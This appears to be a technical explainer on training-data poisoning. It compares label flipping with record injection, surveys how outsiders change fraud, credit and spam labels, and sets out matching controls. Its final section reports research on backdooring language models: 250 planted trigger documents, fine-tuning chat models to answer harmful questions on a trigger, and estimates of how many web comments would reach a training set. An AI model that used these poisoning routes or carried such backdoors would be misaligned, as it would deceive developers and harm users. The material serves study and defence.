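- **Malicious noise** (Valiant, 1985; Kearns and Li, 1993): chance selects each example with probability η, and an adversary replaces the selected examples with anything they like.
- **Nasty noise** (Bshouty and colleagues, 2002): an adversary sees the whole training set first and then chooses which examples to replace, about a share η of them.

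According to Levine and Feizi, Sloan (1995) worked out conditions under which PAC learning remains possible when an attacker flips labels.

Malicious noise is close to data injection. The adversary replaces randomly chosen examples, so it can't remove the most informative ones. Blanc and colleagues describe malicious noise as roughly a clean set of (1 − η)n examples to which the adversary adds ηn. Nasty noise corresponds to an insider who can delete and insert records, and it includes label flipping as a special case.

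The next table shows the lowest error that a deterministic algorithm can guarantee. The two adversarial limits hold for any class of rules that meets mild conditions.

| Corruption | Lowest guaranteed error | At η = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | close to 0, given enough data | close to 0 |
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | 11% |
| Nasty noise | 2η | 20% |

We can derive both adversarial limits from the shop example. Suppose one district receives a share ε of all orders, and the shop has to learn whether all of those orders get paid or none do. An attacker who flips half of the district's labels makes the two cases look identical, with equal numbers of paid and unpaid orders. The detector has to pick one answer, so in one of the two cases it is wrong about the whole district. This attack uses a budget of ε/2, so an attacker with budget η can do it to a district with a share 2η of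 all orders.

If the attacker injects orders instead, genuine orders make up 1 − η of the final set, and those to the district make up ε(1 − η). The attacker must match them with false orders, which is possible if ε(1 − η) is at most η. The largest district they can attack therefore has size η/(1 − η). With a 10% budget, the attacker can make the detector's answer arbitrary for 20% of orders by flipping but only 11% by injecting. Flipping changes only labels, so the 2η limit applies even to an attacker who can't change features.

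Many efficient algorithms can cope with random label noise at any rate below 50%. That is not evidence that they would withstand an attacker who flips even a few percent of the labels, because an attacker concentrates the flips where they change the answer.

The limits in the table apply however much computing time the algorithm has. Blanc and colleagues asked how much corruption an algorithm can tolerate if it must also run in a reasonable time. If the algorithm has to work for any distribution of inputs, nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise. An efficient algorithm for malicious noise can be converted into one for nasty noise at the same noise rate, with about η more error.

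If the distribution of inputs is fixed in advance, the gap can be arbitrarily large, assuming that one-way functions exist, as most cryptography does. The proof uses an artificial learning problem in which the labels encode a secret key. An adversary who can only add examples can contradict a label, which makes one bit of the key unreadable, but the learning algorithm can detect that this bit is corrupted. An adversary who can also remove examples can reverse the bit without leaving any sign. The problem uses an error-correcting code that can recover from many unreadable bits but from far fewer reversed ones.

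For algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, the gap shrinks to a factor of two. An efficient algorithm of this kind that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2, and Blanc and colleagues prove that no better general conversion exists. Logistic regression only partly ignores contradictory pairs, because each pair adds px + (p − 1)x = (2p − 1)x to the gradient, which is zero only at p = 0.5. The gradient estimate was also two injected copies per flip at p = 0.5.

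### Experiments with both methods

Few experiments compare adding a record with editing a label on the same task, even when their descriptions suggest they do. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) compares a "label flip attack" with images designed to damage the model. Both attacks used poisoned images equal in number to 3% of the training set. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

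| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | Loss from "label flip" | Loss from designed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | logistic regression | 92.4% | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST | three-layer network | 98.0% | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST | convolutional network | 99.1% | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional network | 69.4% | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 0.16 | 5.54 |

Both columns of figures measure injection. The paper's formula for the label flip attack copies existing images, gives the copies wrong labels and adds them to the training set, while the originals stay with their correct labels. The difference between the columns therefore shows how much an attacker gains by designing the features, not how much stronger injection is than label flipping.

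In another test, Lu and colleagues raised the label flip budget to 100%, and the two MNIST networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points. They take this as further evidence that neural networks withstand massive label noise. But at that budget their method adds one mislabelled copy of every original, so half the labels in the final set are still correct, whereas editing 100% of the existing labels would have left none correct.

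Lu and colleagues trained a second network to produce all the designed images together, as an approximate solution to the two-level optimisation problem. This took 75 hours for the convolutional network on MNIST, while the mislabelled copies needed no optimisation. An older method, which optimised images one at a time, took 2,153 hours and lowered that network's accuracy by only 0.09 points, although earlier work had found it effective on 1,000 images.

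The benefit also depended on knowing the victim's model. Images designed against logistic regression lowered the accuracy of the two neural networks by 0.12 and 0.27 points, little more than mislabelled copies did. Images designed against the convolutional network worked on all three models.

In their regression study, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues identify label-only control as a separate case but test only attackers who control both labels and features, so their experiments can't show the effect of either kind of control alone. They also describe the attacker as injecting records, but their algorithms replace a batch of clean records with poisoned ones. Each replacement is two changes by Levine and Feizi's count, so at a given percentage of poison, these attackers are stronger than customers who can only add records.

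In regression, someone who edits labels can also choose how far to change each one. With squared error, a record contributes (f(x) − y)x to the gradient, where f(x) is the predicted number and y is the label. Increasing the label by d changes that contribution by −d · x. For a label such as an interest rate, d can be as large as the system accepts, whereas a false "paid" label in classification is off by only one.

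*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares two attacks that both edit existing records. The models it tests read labelled rows alongside each new case instead of training on them. In the label-flipping attack, the attacker relabels some malicious rows as benign without changing their features. In the backdoor attack, the attacker also adds a trigger to the relabelled rows. The experiment can therefore show what access to features adds to access to labels, but neither attacker adds rows. Flipping succeeds if it lowers accuracy on ordinary cases, while the backdoor succeeds if malicious rows with the trigger are classified as benign.

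Fashoto, Olamijuwon and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the shop's case in *A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label-Flipping Attacks*. They used card transactions from September 2013 and poisoned 5% of the fraudulent training data and 15% of the legitimate data. They tried random flips, strategically chosen flips and a backdoor on three kinds of model that combine many decision trees. They describe label flipping as altering class labels in the training data, which matches the narrow sense of the term. Their summary mentions triggers for the backdoor but not whether the attacker added records or edited existing ones.

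Fashoto and colleagues conclude that strategic flipping did the most damage. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a detector that ranks every fraud above every legitimate payment. The highest score under attack was 0.89, for a random forest with a backdoor, and the lowest was 0.62, for AdaBoost after strategic flips. A good backdoor leaves performance on ordinary transactions intact, so the high score doesn't mean that the backdoor failed.

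The two scores also come from different models, and the choice of model can affect accuracy as much as the attack does. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels in MNIST lowered logistic regression's accuracy by about seven percentage points, while a random forest's accuracy never fell by more than 0.75 points.

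## How an outsider gets a label changed: late payment, disputes, support cases and user reports

Few outsiders can access an organisation's label database, but organisations change labels themselves when they receive new information, much of it from outsiders. For example, a customer pays an invoice late, a cardholder disputes a payment, a caller tells customer support that the shop made a mistake, or an email user clicks "not spam". Anyone who can use such a channel dishonestly has indirect write access to some labels. The change affects the model only if it is made before the organisation takes a snapshot of the labels for training.

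### The life of a label

At the shop, an order starts with the provisional label "not paid", which a payment or a support case can correct until label maturity.

Card payments are labelled differently. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues described the system their industrial partner used. A model scores each authorised payment and raises alerts on the riskiest. Investigators phone the cardholders and label those payments "genuine" or "fraudulent", usually along with other recent payments on the same card. They can check only a few alerts a day, so most payments have no label until the cardholder disputes them. If enough time passes without a dispute, the system labels the payment genuine by default.

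| Stage | Shop that sends invoices | Card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A customer places an order | The system authorises a payment |
| Provisional label | "Not paid" until the money arrives | None, unless an investigator checks the payment |
| Correction | Late payment or support case | Cardholder's dispute |
| Label maturity | 90 days after the order | For example, a month without a dispute |
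| Snapshot and retraining | Once a month | Once a day |

An investigator's label therefore depends partly on what somebody says on the phone, and such a label can carry extra weight. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues proposed training one classifier only on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed ones, then averaging their fraud probabilities, so that the many old labels don't outweigh the few recent ones. With 1,000 investigators' labels and a million delayed ones, one false label would be 0.1% of the first training set but only 0.0001% of the second, and the average gives both classifiers equal weight.

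### Late payment

In the earlier example of an order placed on 10 March and paid for on 20 April, the shop looks up every label again for each snapshot. Other designs give different results.

| How the shop handles labels | 1 April | 1 May | 1 June | 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks them up again until day 90 | not paid | **paid** | **paid** | **paid** |
| Freezes them at the first snapshot | not paid | not paid | not paid | not paid |
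| Leaves orders out until day 90 | (absent) | (absent) | (absent) | **paid** |

A shop with no cut-off would change the label even if the customer waited until 20 June, 102 days after ordering.

Freezing labels at the first snapshot blocks the attack, but it also leaves every honest customer who forgot an invoice labelled as a fraudster. It also treats orders unequally, because by 1 April a customer who ordered on 2 March has had 30 days to pay, while one who ordered on 30 March has had two. A better rule is to label every order by whether it was paid within 30 days and leave younger orders out of the snapshot. The order of 10 March then stays labelled as unpaid in the training data, because the money came after 41 days, but the shop's accounts can still show the invoice as settled.

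However, waiting for labels means leaving out recent examples. Tittelfitz (2023), of the fraud-prevention team at Amazon Web Services, points out in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* that these examples are especially valuable when fraudsters keep changing their methods.

Late payment works only on orders the attacker placed, and it costs the price of goods they already have. If a single fraudster placed all ten unpaid orders in the earlier parcel locker example, at €300 each, paying for six would change the majority label and cost €1,800. Outnumbering the unpaid orders with new paid ones would take eleven orders, at a total of €3,300, but the fraudster would receive eleven more parcels. If they could resell those goods for 70% of the price, the net cost would be €990. In this example, injection is cheaper whenever the goods resell for more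 than about 45% of their price.

The benefit is also short-lived. After six late payments, the group contains six paid orders and four unpaid ones, so two more unpaid orders bring it back to a tie. The fraudster can place more than two before the model is next retrained, but a shop can contain the loss by capping unpaid invoices per customer or address, whatever the model predicts.

F-Secure calls late payment label flipping, which fits the definition if an earlier snapshot already contained the order. But the old label was true when the shop recorded it, and the new one is true because the customer has since paid. Comparing the final training set with the one the shop would have had without the attack shows what the attacker changed.

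If the attacker placed the order only to poison the model, the order wouldn't exist without the attack. Paying for it late therefore adds one paid record to the training set, as an injection would, only with a delay. If the order was an ordinary theft and the fraudster decides a month later to pay for it, the payment flips a label. This has a double effect because the set loses an unpaid record and gains a paid one. The shop's database looks the same in both cases, and a search for incorrect labels would find nothing in either. A payment deadline works against both because it doesn't depend on why the customer paid late.

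Shops that let customers pay in instalments typically base how long they wait before labelling a transaction on the due date of the first instalment, according to *Labeling best practices*, customer documentation from the fraud-detection company SEON. If a shop took one payment out of four as proof of a good customer and never revised the label, a false history would cost an attacker a quarter of what it would if every purchase had to be paid in full. The shop can avoid this by revising the label after a later default, or by waiting for more instalments before labelling.

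### Support cases

F-Secure's other route uses customer support. The attacker reports that the shop has classified certain transactions "incorrectly", and the shop changes their historical labels. A customer can object to a "fraudulent" label on an unpaid order or report a paid order as fraud. If support fails to check who is asking, the attacker might also get another customer's order relabeled.

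A support claim costs little compared with a late payment, but a staff member or an automatic rule has to accept it. Suppose the fraudster with ten unpaid orders contests all ten, and support independently accepts each claim with a probability of 30%. On average three labels change, and the chance of changing the necessary six is just under 5%. The fraudster has no more orders to contest after the refusals, whereas someone who injects records can always place another order.

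A shop can't simply stop accepting disputes, because honest customers need them, and without them the detector would keep training on its own false alarms. Tittelfitz assumes that all wrong labels are undetected frauds recorded as legitimate. He explains that the opposite error may be much less common in practice, because customers can dispute a wrong decision and the business can then reinstate the account and correct the label.

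Once support has accepted a claim, changing the label can take a single command. AWS's *UpdateEventLabel* documents such a command for Amazon Fraud Detector, a service that has been closed to new customers since November 2025. The command gives a stored event a new label. It requires the event's identifier, its type, the new label and a time for that label, and has no field for a reason or a support case number. AWS's *Amazon Fraud Detector now supports event datasets* (2021) explains that AWS customers can use the stored events directly to retrain a model. A person who phones a business's support line has no permission to run the command, but a support tool that runs it whenever an employee closes a case would in effect give the caller that permission.

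The most useful control is to let support cancel an invoice or reopen an account at once, but require someone else to review the request before the training label changes. For each change, the shop should also log the old label, the new one, the employee and the evidence. If it later discovers that a group of claims was false, it will need the old labels to undo the changes and retrain. A limit on label changes per customer helps too, but the shop should count changes by delivery address or payment method as well as by account, since accounts are easy to open.

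### Payment disputes

In a chargeback, the bank that issued a card returns a payment to the cardholder. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018), a study of fraud control at Microsoft, describes chargebacks as one of the most common fraud labels in online commerce. A chargeback changes a label from "legitimate" to "fraudulent", so it could help someone who wants the shop to turn away good customers, such as a competitor, but not a thief who wants the detector to accept their next order.

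Suppose 100 honest customers in one district have each paid for one order, and the shop rejects new orders from any group in which at least 20% of orders went unpaid. An attacker who places 25 orders there, pays for them and successfully disputes the payments raises the unpaid share to 25 out of 125, or 20%. The attacker gets the money back, and mainly risks having a dispute refused or losing the use of the card. The shop loses the goods and the sales it then refuses. This is delayed injection if the orders exist only for the attack, because the attacker cannot dispute the honest customers' payments.

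As with late payment, whether the label is false depends on its meaning. "Fraudulent" is correct if it means that the shop never got its money, but wrong if it means that somebody used a stolen card. Even honest chargebacks create this confusion. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) notes that cardholders also request chargebacks for reasons other than fraud, and that the procedure originally protected buyers whose goods were not of the expected quality. A shop can reduce the damage by recording why each payment was lost and training its stolen-card detector only on the relevant cases. SEON likewise recommends labels that give the specific reason instead of calling everything "fraud".

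Freezing labels early is a poor defence against false disputes, because honest disputes take so long to arrive. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay at Ant International, a payments company. The table shows the chargebacks that the company had recorded by 26 October for payments made in April and May 2026.

| Days since payment | Chargebacks already reported | Chargebacks still to come |
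|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.1% | 35.9% |
| 60 | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| 90 | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| 120 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

If a company froze its labels after 30 days and treated undisputed payments as legitimate, it would mislabel more than a third of the payments that later ended in a chargeback. The freeze also wouldn't stop a dishonest cardholder, who can file the dispute in the first month. Freezing labels after 120 days would lose few honest disputes, but it would only prevent changes to the labels of older payments.

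Fraud-detection vendors give their clients conflicting advice about this delay. Ekata's *What is customer outcomes data?* asks for outcomes only after they have matured, which it says typically takes 60 to 90 days for chargebacks. SEON wants each label as soon as the client has verified the outcome, because one of its models retrains daily and another can retrain several times a day. Transmit Security's *Feedback loop best practices* also asks for early labels, but only after reliable confirmation, such as a manual investigation or a confirmed chargeback. Fast feedback helps the detector learn about new kinds of fraud, but it also gives a false label more chances to influence the model before anyone corrects it.

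A company can also estimate the final number of frauds from the early reports. With Ant's figures, a company that had received 64 chargebacks after 30 days would expect about 100 in total. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that such estimates fail when customers start reporting faster or more slowly. If only 50 of the 100 had arrived by day 30, the company would expect 78 and might think that fraud had fallen. The method also estimates only a total, so it can help staff monitor the detector but can't supply the missing training labels for individual payments.

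Merchants are outsiders to Stripe, but they too can label their own customers' payments. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* explains how a business that accepts payments through Stripe can refund a payment and mark it as fraudulent. Stripe's risk models use such feedback, and they learn from data across its whole network of businesses. For each false report, the merchant has to refund the payment. The report also puts the customer's email address and card on a block list, which can harm the customer even if the report never changes a model. A payment company can reduce the effect of false reports by limiting how much any one merchant's reports count.

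### Credit records

Lenders train models on past loans, labelled by whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes an attacker who flips these labels on chosen past profiles so that the model approves risky loans or refuses good borrowers. In the United States, borrowers can legally get their records changed by disputing entries in their credit reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires a credit bureau to correct or delete an entry that it cannot verify.

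Changing an entry in a credit report doesn't necessarily change a training label. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (Maurino, 2025) uses a public data set of 32,581 loans. The label records whether the borrower defaulted on the loan, and one of the features records whether the credit bureau's file shows an earlier default. A borrower who gets an old default removed from the file improves that feature on their next application, but the old loan's label stays the same in the original lender's data unless that lender also accepts the correction. A dispute changes the label directly only if the model learns from the bureau's own records of how loans ended, as general-purpose credit scores do.

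There is evidence that false labels can seriously harm a financial model, but producing enough of them would take more access than a few dishonest borrowers have. *When AI Meets Wall Street* reports an experiment on insurance claims in which randomly flipping 5% of the labels reduced the share of frauds detected from 88% to 47%. That is far more harm than random flips usually do, and it would take 5,000 false labels in a set of 100,000 claims. Maurino corrupted 30% and 50% of the loan labels to test ten kinds of model, which is a better simulation of bad record-keeping than of an attack through disputes. A false dispute shows that the person who filed it has access to the record, but not that they meant to poison a model, since people normally file one to get a cleaner credit file.

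### Labels that nobody changes

An attacker can also get a false label by giving the company no reason to correct it. Tittelfitz describes fraudsters who try out different account details to see which ones get past the detector, then abandon the accounts. Such an account may look fraudulent, but it was never used for anything that would justify action against it, so the company may record it as legitimate. He adds that fraudsters may sometimes create and abandon accounts to poison the data, which would make those accounts mislabelled insertions.

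An attacker can get a fraud labelled genuine if the system assigns that label by default. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' system eventually treats every undisputed payment as genuine, including frauds that neither the bank nor the cardholder noticed. The bank simulated by Paladini and colleagues had the same weakness. An organisation can choose a different default. AWS's *LabelSchema* lets the operator ignore unlabelled events or count all of them as fraud, and AWS recommends ignoring them when most events have labels. Ignoring them stops unnoticed frauds from being labelled genuine by default. In a system like Dal Pozzolo and colleagues', however, it would also remove most of the genuine payments, because hardly anyone confirms that a payment was genuine.

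False "legitimate" labels can do harm even if the model never trains on them. A company normally uses a separate validation set to choose the score above which its detector rejects an account, so that it rejects only a tolerable share of legitimate customers. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 accounts labelled legitimate in that set are really fraudulent. The detector rejects 99 of the 9,900 honest accounts, which is 1%, and 80 of the 100 fraudulent ones. The company counts all 179 as false alarms, a rate of 1.79%. If its limit is 1%, it will raise the threshold and let more fraud through, although the detector was already within the limit.

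Tittelfitz found that mislabelled validation data could make the false-alarm rate appear as much as 190% higher than it was. His team's models were generally robust to wrong labels in training, so the team was more concerned about the threshold. Controls on label changes should therefore cover the validation set as well as the training set.

### User reports as labels

Email providers ask users to report spam that reached the inbox and legitimate mail that went to the spam folder. The filter's own decision serves as a message's provisional label, and each report counts as a vote to change it. A filter that learns from a "report spam" button generally assumes that unreported messages are legitimate.

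Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, found that spammers were using bots to control accounts they had broken into at a large web mail provider. The spammers sent their own messages to these accounts and used the accounts to vote "not spam" on them, so that the filter would treat the messages as legitimate and the spammers could keep sending from the same internet addresses for longer. Ramachandran and colleagues call this vote gaming. Using four months of voting data, they developed a method that identified 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised.

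In vote gaming, the attacker writes the message as the sender and votes on its label as the recipient. If the provider has already stored the message as spam in a snapshot, the vote flips that label. If the vote arrives before the first snapshot, the message enters the training set as a mislabelled insertion. In either case, the attacker doesn't need to deceive honest recipients of the same spam into voting for it.

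Bursztein, an anti-abuse specialist at Google, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counts at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. His account is good evidence that attackers try this on purpose, but he doesn't say how much damage the attempts did, so it is weak evidence of how well the tactic works.

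Attackers can also falsely report legitimate content as abusive. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponization and lists taking down competitors and revenge among the motives. His best-known example is a group of users of the message board 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. They were targeting the app's ranking, and ratings of this kind may never train a model. But if a provider uses abuse reports both to punish senders and to train its filter, false reports can get legitimate senders punished and also corrupt the filter's training labels. Bursztein advises providers to check that reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence before imposing a penalty.

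Some reporting systems let people add records instead of changing labels. *SpamDam* (2024) collects spam text messages that people have posted about on Twitter and Weibo, and uses them to train a detector. Somebody who reports a harmless message there adds a new record labelled "spam". They can't add one labelled "legitimate" this way, because legitimate messages come from other data sets. *SpamDam* tested an untargeted attack with such false reports and found that the detector's recall (the share of spam it caught) fell by at most 1.60%. However, these reports mainly teach a detector to block legitimate messages, so recall isn't the measure most likely to suffer.

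Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, who studied label flipping against SVMs, gave two examples of systems in which users can supply false labels: collaborative spam filters and PDFRate, an online service that checks PDF files for malware.

To stop a small group from dominating the training data, Bursztein suggests limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each user's reports less weight the more they submit. Suppose a provider counts a user's first report fully, the second as one half, the third as one third, and so on. A thousand reports from one account then have a total weight of only

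1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000 ≈ 7.5.

A thousand accounts that send one report each still have a combined weight of 1,000, so the rule works against one persistent user but not against someone who controls as many accounts as Ramachandran and colleagues found. Bursztein notes that rate limits encourage attackers to buy accounts, and that the industry's use of these limits has helped create a busy black market for accounts.

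The provider also has to decide which accounts to trust. Ramachandran and colleagues' method wrongly flagged 0.17% of honest accounts, which would be 170,000 people at a provider with 100 million honest users. Ignoring their votes would do them little harm, but closing their accounts would do a lot. Bursztein warns that attackers sometimes promote innocent people's content to hide their own activity or to get those people punished, so whoever benefits from false reports isn't necessarily responsible for them. Likewise, a customer whose order suddenly changes from "fraudulent" to "legitimate" didn't necessarily cause the change.

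### Recorded attacks and matching controls

Of the routes covered here, only user reports have a documented history of deliberate abuse. F-Secure and Help Net Security describe late payment and support cases as possible attacks, but neither reports that anyone has used them to poison a detector. Tittelfitz also presents deliberately abandoned accounts as a possibility. In 2023, Paladini and colleagues simulated poisoning attacks on fraud detection in what was, to their knowledge, the first work on the subject. Late payments, appeals and chargebacks are common, but they show only that outsiders can get labels changed.

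Fraudsters may have little reason to try poisoning a training set. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that they would struggle to inject enough transactions to affect training. This objection is stronger for attacks on a whole model than for attacks on a small group of similar orders, where half a dozen changed labels can be enough. Spammers are in a better position because each false vote takes almost no money or effort once they control the accounts.

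| Route | Change of label | Whose records | Cost to the attacker | Who can refuse | Matching control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | "not paid" to "paid" | Their own orders | Price of the goods | The shop, by not updating the label | Same payment deadline for every order, then a frozen label |
| Support case | Either direction | Their own, or another customer's if identity checks fail | Time | Support staff or an automatic rule | Separate review, logged changes, limit per customer and address |
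| Payment dispute | "legitimate" to "fraudulent" | Their own payments | Little if the dispute succeeds | The bank | Separate labels for different reasons, limit per card and address |
| Merchant's fraud report | "legitimate" to "fraudulent" | Payments to that merchant | The refund | The payment company | Limit on each merchant's influence |
| Credit dispute | "defaulted" to "repaid" or no entry | Their own loans | Time | The credit bureau or lender | Logged evidence, with the old label kept |
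| Abandoned account | None: the false "legitimate" label stays | Their own accounts | Opening the accounts | The company, by leaving the account unlabelled | Exclusion of unlabelled records |
| Vote on an email | Either direction | Messages sent to accounts they control | Getting the accounts | The email provider | Limit per account, less weight for repeated or suspicious votes |

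## Language models: planted documents and dishonest ratings

A language model learns in several stages. In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, and train the model to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. For a document with tokens t₁ to tₘ, the loss is

−log p(t₁) − log p(t₂ | t₁) − … − log p(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁),

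where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The document already contains the right answer to every prediction, so pretraining needs no separate labels, and an outsider has none to flip. But anyone who writes a document supplies both the questions and the answers. Planting text therefore gives an attacker as much control as inserting a record with a label of their choice.

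Labels return in the later stages, when people write model answers, compare answers or rate them.

| Training data | Features | Label | What an attacker may be able to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | The preceding text | None, apart from the next token | Pages, edits and comments |
| Example answers | A prompt | An answer to imitate | Both, if they work as a contractor who writes examples |
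| Comparisons | A prompt and two answers | Which answer is better | The label only, if they work as an annotator |
| User ratings | A prompt and one answer | Thumbs up or thumbs down | The prompt and the label |

### Getting text into the collection

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so.

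The first method works on collections of captioned images. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses and captions, and each developer who uses it downloads the images from those addresses. If the owner of a domain lets it expire, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture. In 2023, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M this way for no more than $60 a year.

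The buyer can't change the captions, because the list fixes them, so the attack is input modification. But the buyer can still produce wrong labels by choosing which domains to buy. Carlini and colleagues looked for captions that already named the wrong class and replaced the pictures behind them, only in their own copy of the data. With 1,000 images replaced, 0.00025% of the set, the trained model put the target picture in the wrong class 60% of the time. They found no sign that anyone had used the method on a real collection. The maintainers of six collections have since published checksums that reveal a swapped image.

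The second way uses Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots of it, and a snapshot keeps a malicious edit even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. The program that makes the snapshots visits articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article. They estimated that well-timed edits could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits, and expect that limits on editing and bans on internet addresses would keep a real attacker far below these figures.

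### Why 250 documents can be enough

Until 2025, researchers usually stated the amount of pretraining data an attacker could poison as a percentage of the total. One earlier experiment poisoned 0.1%, which for a model trained on 260 billion tokens would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 such documents were enough.

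The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, so the larger models in this group also trained on more clean text. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on either half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. They were trying to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

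Success was measured by how much the trigger raised the model's perplexity, which increases as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

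The subpopulation attacks of Jagielski and colleagues suggest why the amount of clean text matters so little. In those attacks, the number of poisoned records needed depended on how many genuine records the attacked group contained. A rare trigger phrase appears in hardly any genuine documents, however much other text the developer adds, so the planted documents have very few to outnumber. This doesn't explain why the minimum number of planted documents lies between 100 and 250, and that number may not hold for other behaviours.

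Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with documents that switched from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. The poisoned fine-tuning examples are mislabelled insertions, because the attacker writes both the prompt and the answer to imitate.

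The experiments do not show that 250 documents are enough to compromise a finished product, for two reasons. First, the backdoor may not last. The German-switching backdoor gradually weakened when the researchers continued training the model on clean text, and they did not test whether any pretraining backdoor survives the full training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Second, the researchers put the documents straight into the training set, whereas an outsider has to get them collected by the crawler and past the developer's filters.

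### From a web comment to the training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text gets that far. Their attacker posts comments on other people's web pages with automated tools, and doesn't know which pages a developer will use. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters).

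For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced comments in their copies of the pages with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. A standard program for extracting a page's main text kept 71.9% of these insertions.

The last probability comes from the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training set. Simple rules on length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8% of the pages with comments, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the rest. Together they let through 5.5%. The whole chain gives

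0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker who wants n planted documents in the training set must try about n/p pages. For 250 documents, that is 250/0.00134, or about 186,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment system. An attacker who skips such pages can leave out the first factor and needs only 250/(0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 comments. Both figures assume that the crawler visits the page after the comment appears and that the site accepts the comment, although many sites have spam protection that isn't visible in the page's code.

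Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. However, an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach 0.13%.

Combining the two studies is also less reliable than the arithmetic makes it appear. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of gibberish, whereas the comments that passed the filters were short, readable questions and answers. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims.

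They therefore tested planted claims separately by training models to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. For each of three pairs of companies, they wrote 60 questions with biased answers, used 40 for poisoning and kept 20 for testing. After pretraining, they gave each model clean instruction tuning, which teaches it to answer requests. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the poisoned model preferred the attacker's company than a clean model of the same size did.

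| Parameters | Poisoned share of tokens | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 | 60% |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 | 14% |
| 709 million | 0.1% | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 | 21% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

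The poison clearly changed the pretrained models, but clean instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger ones. With only 60 test questions, a remaining shift of one to three points is weak evidence that the effect lasted. The poisoned text in these runs looked like a chat transcript, which a filter could easily catch. Without the speaker labels, the largest model showed no remaining effect after tuning, even at the highest dose.

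The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest dose was about 520,000 tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, an attacker would need more than 10,000 surviving comments. If 0.13% of comments survive, the attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages, compared with 186,000 for 250 documents.

The results before tuning also fit the view that the absolute amount of poison matters more than its share. With a poison share of 0.01%, the smallest model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points, while the largest, with a share of 0.001%, was trained on twice as many and shifted by 11.2.

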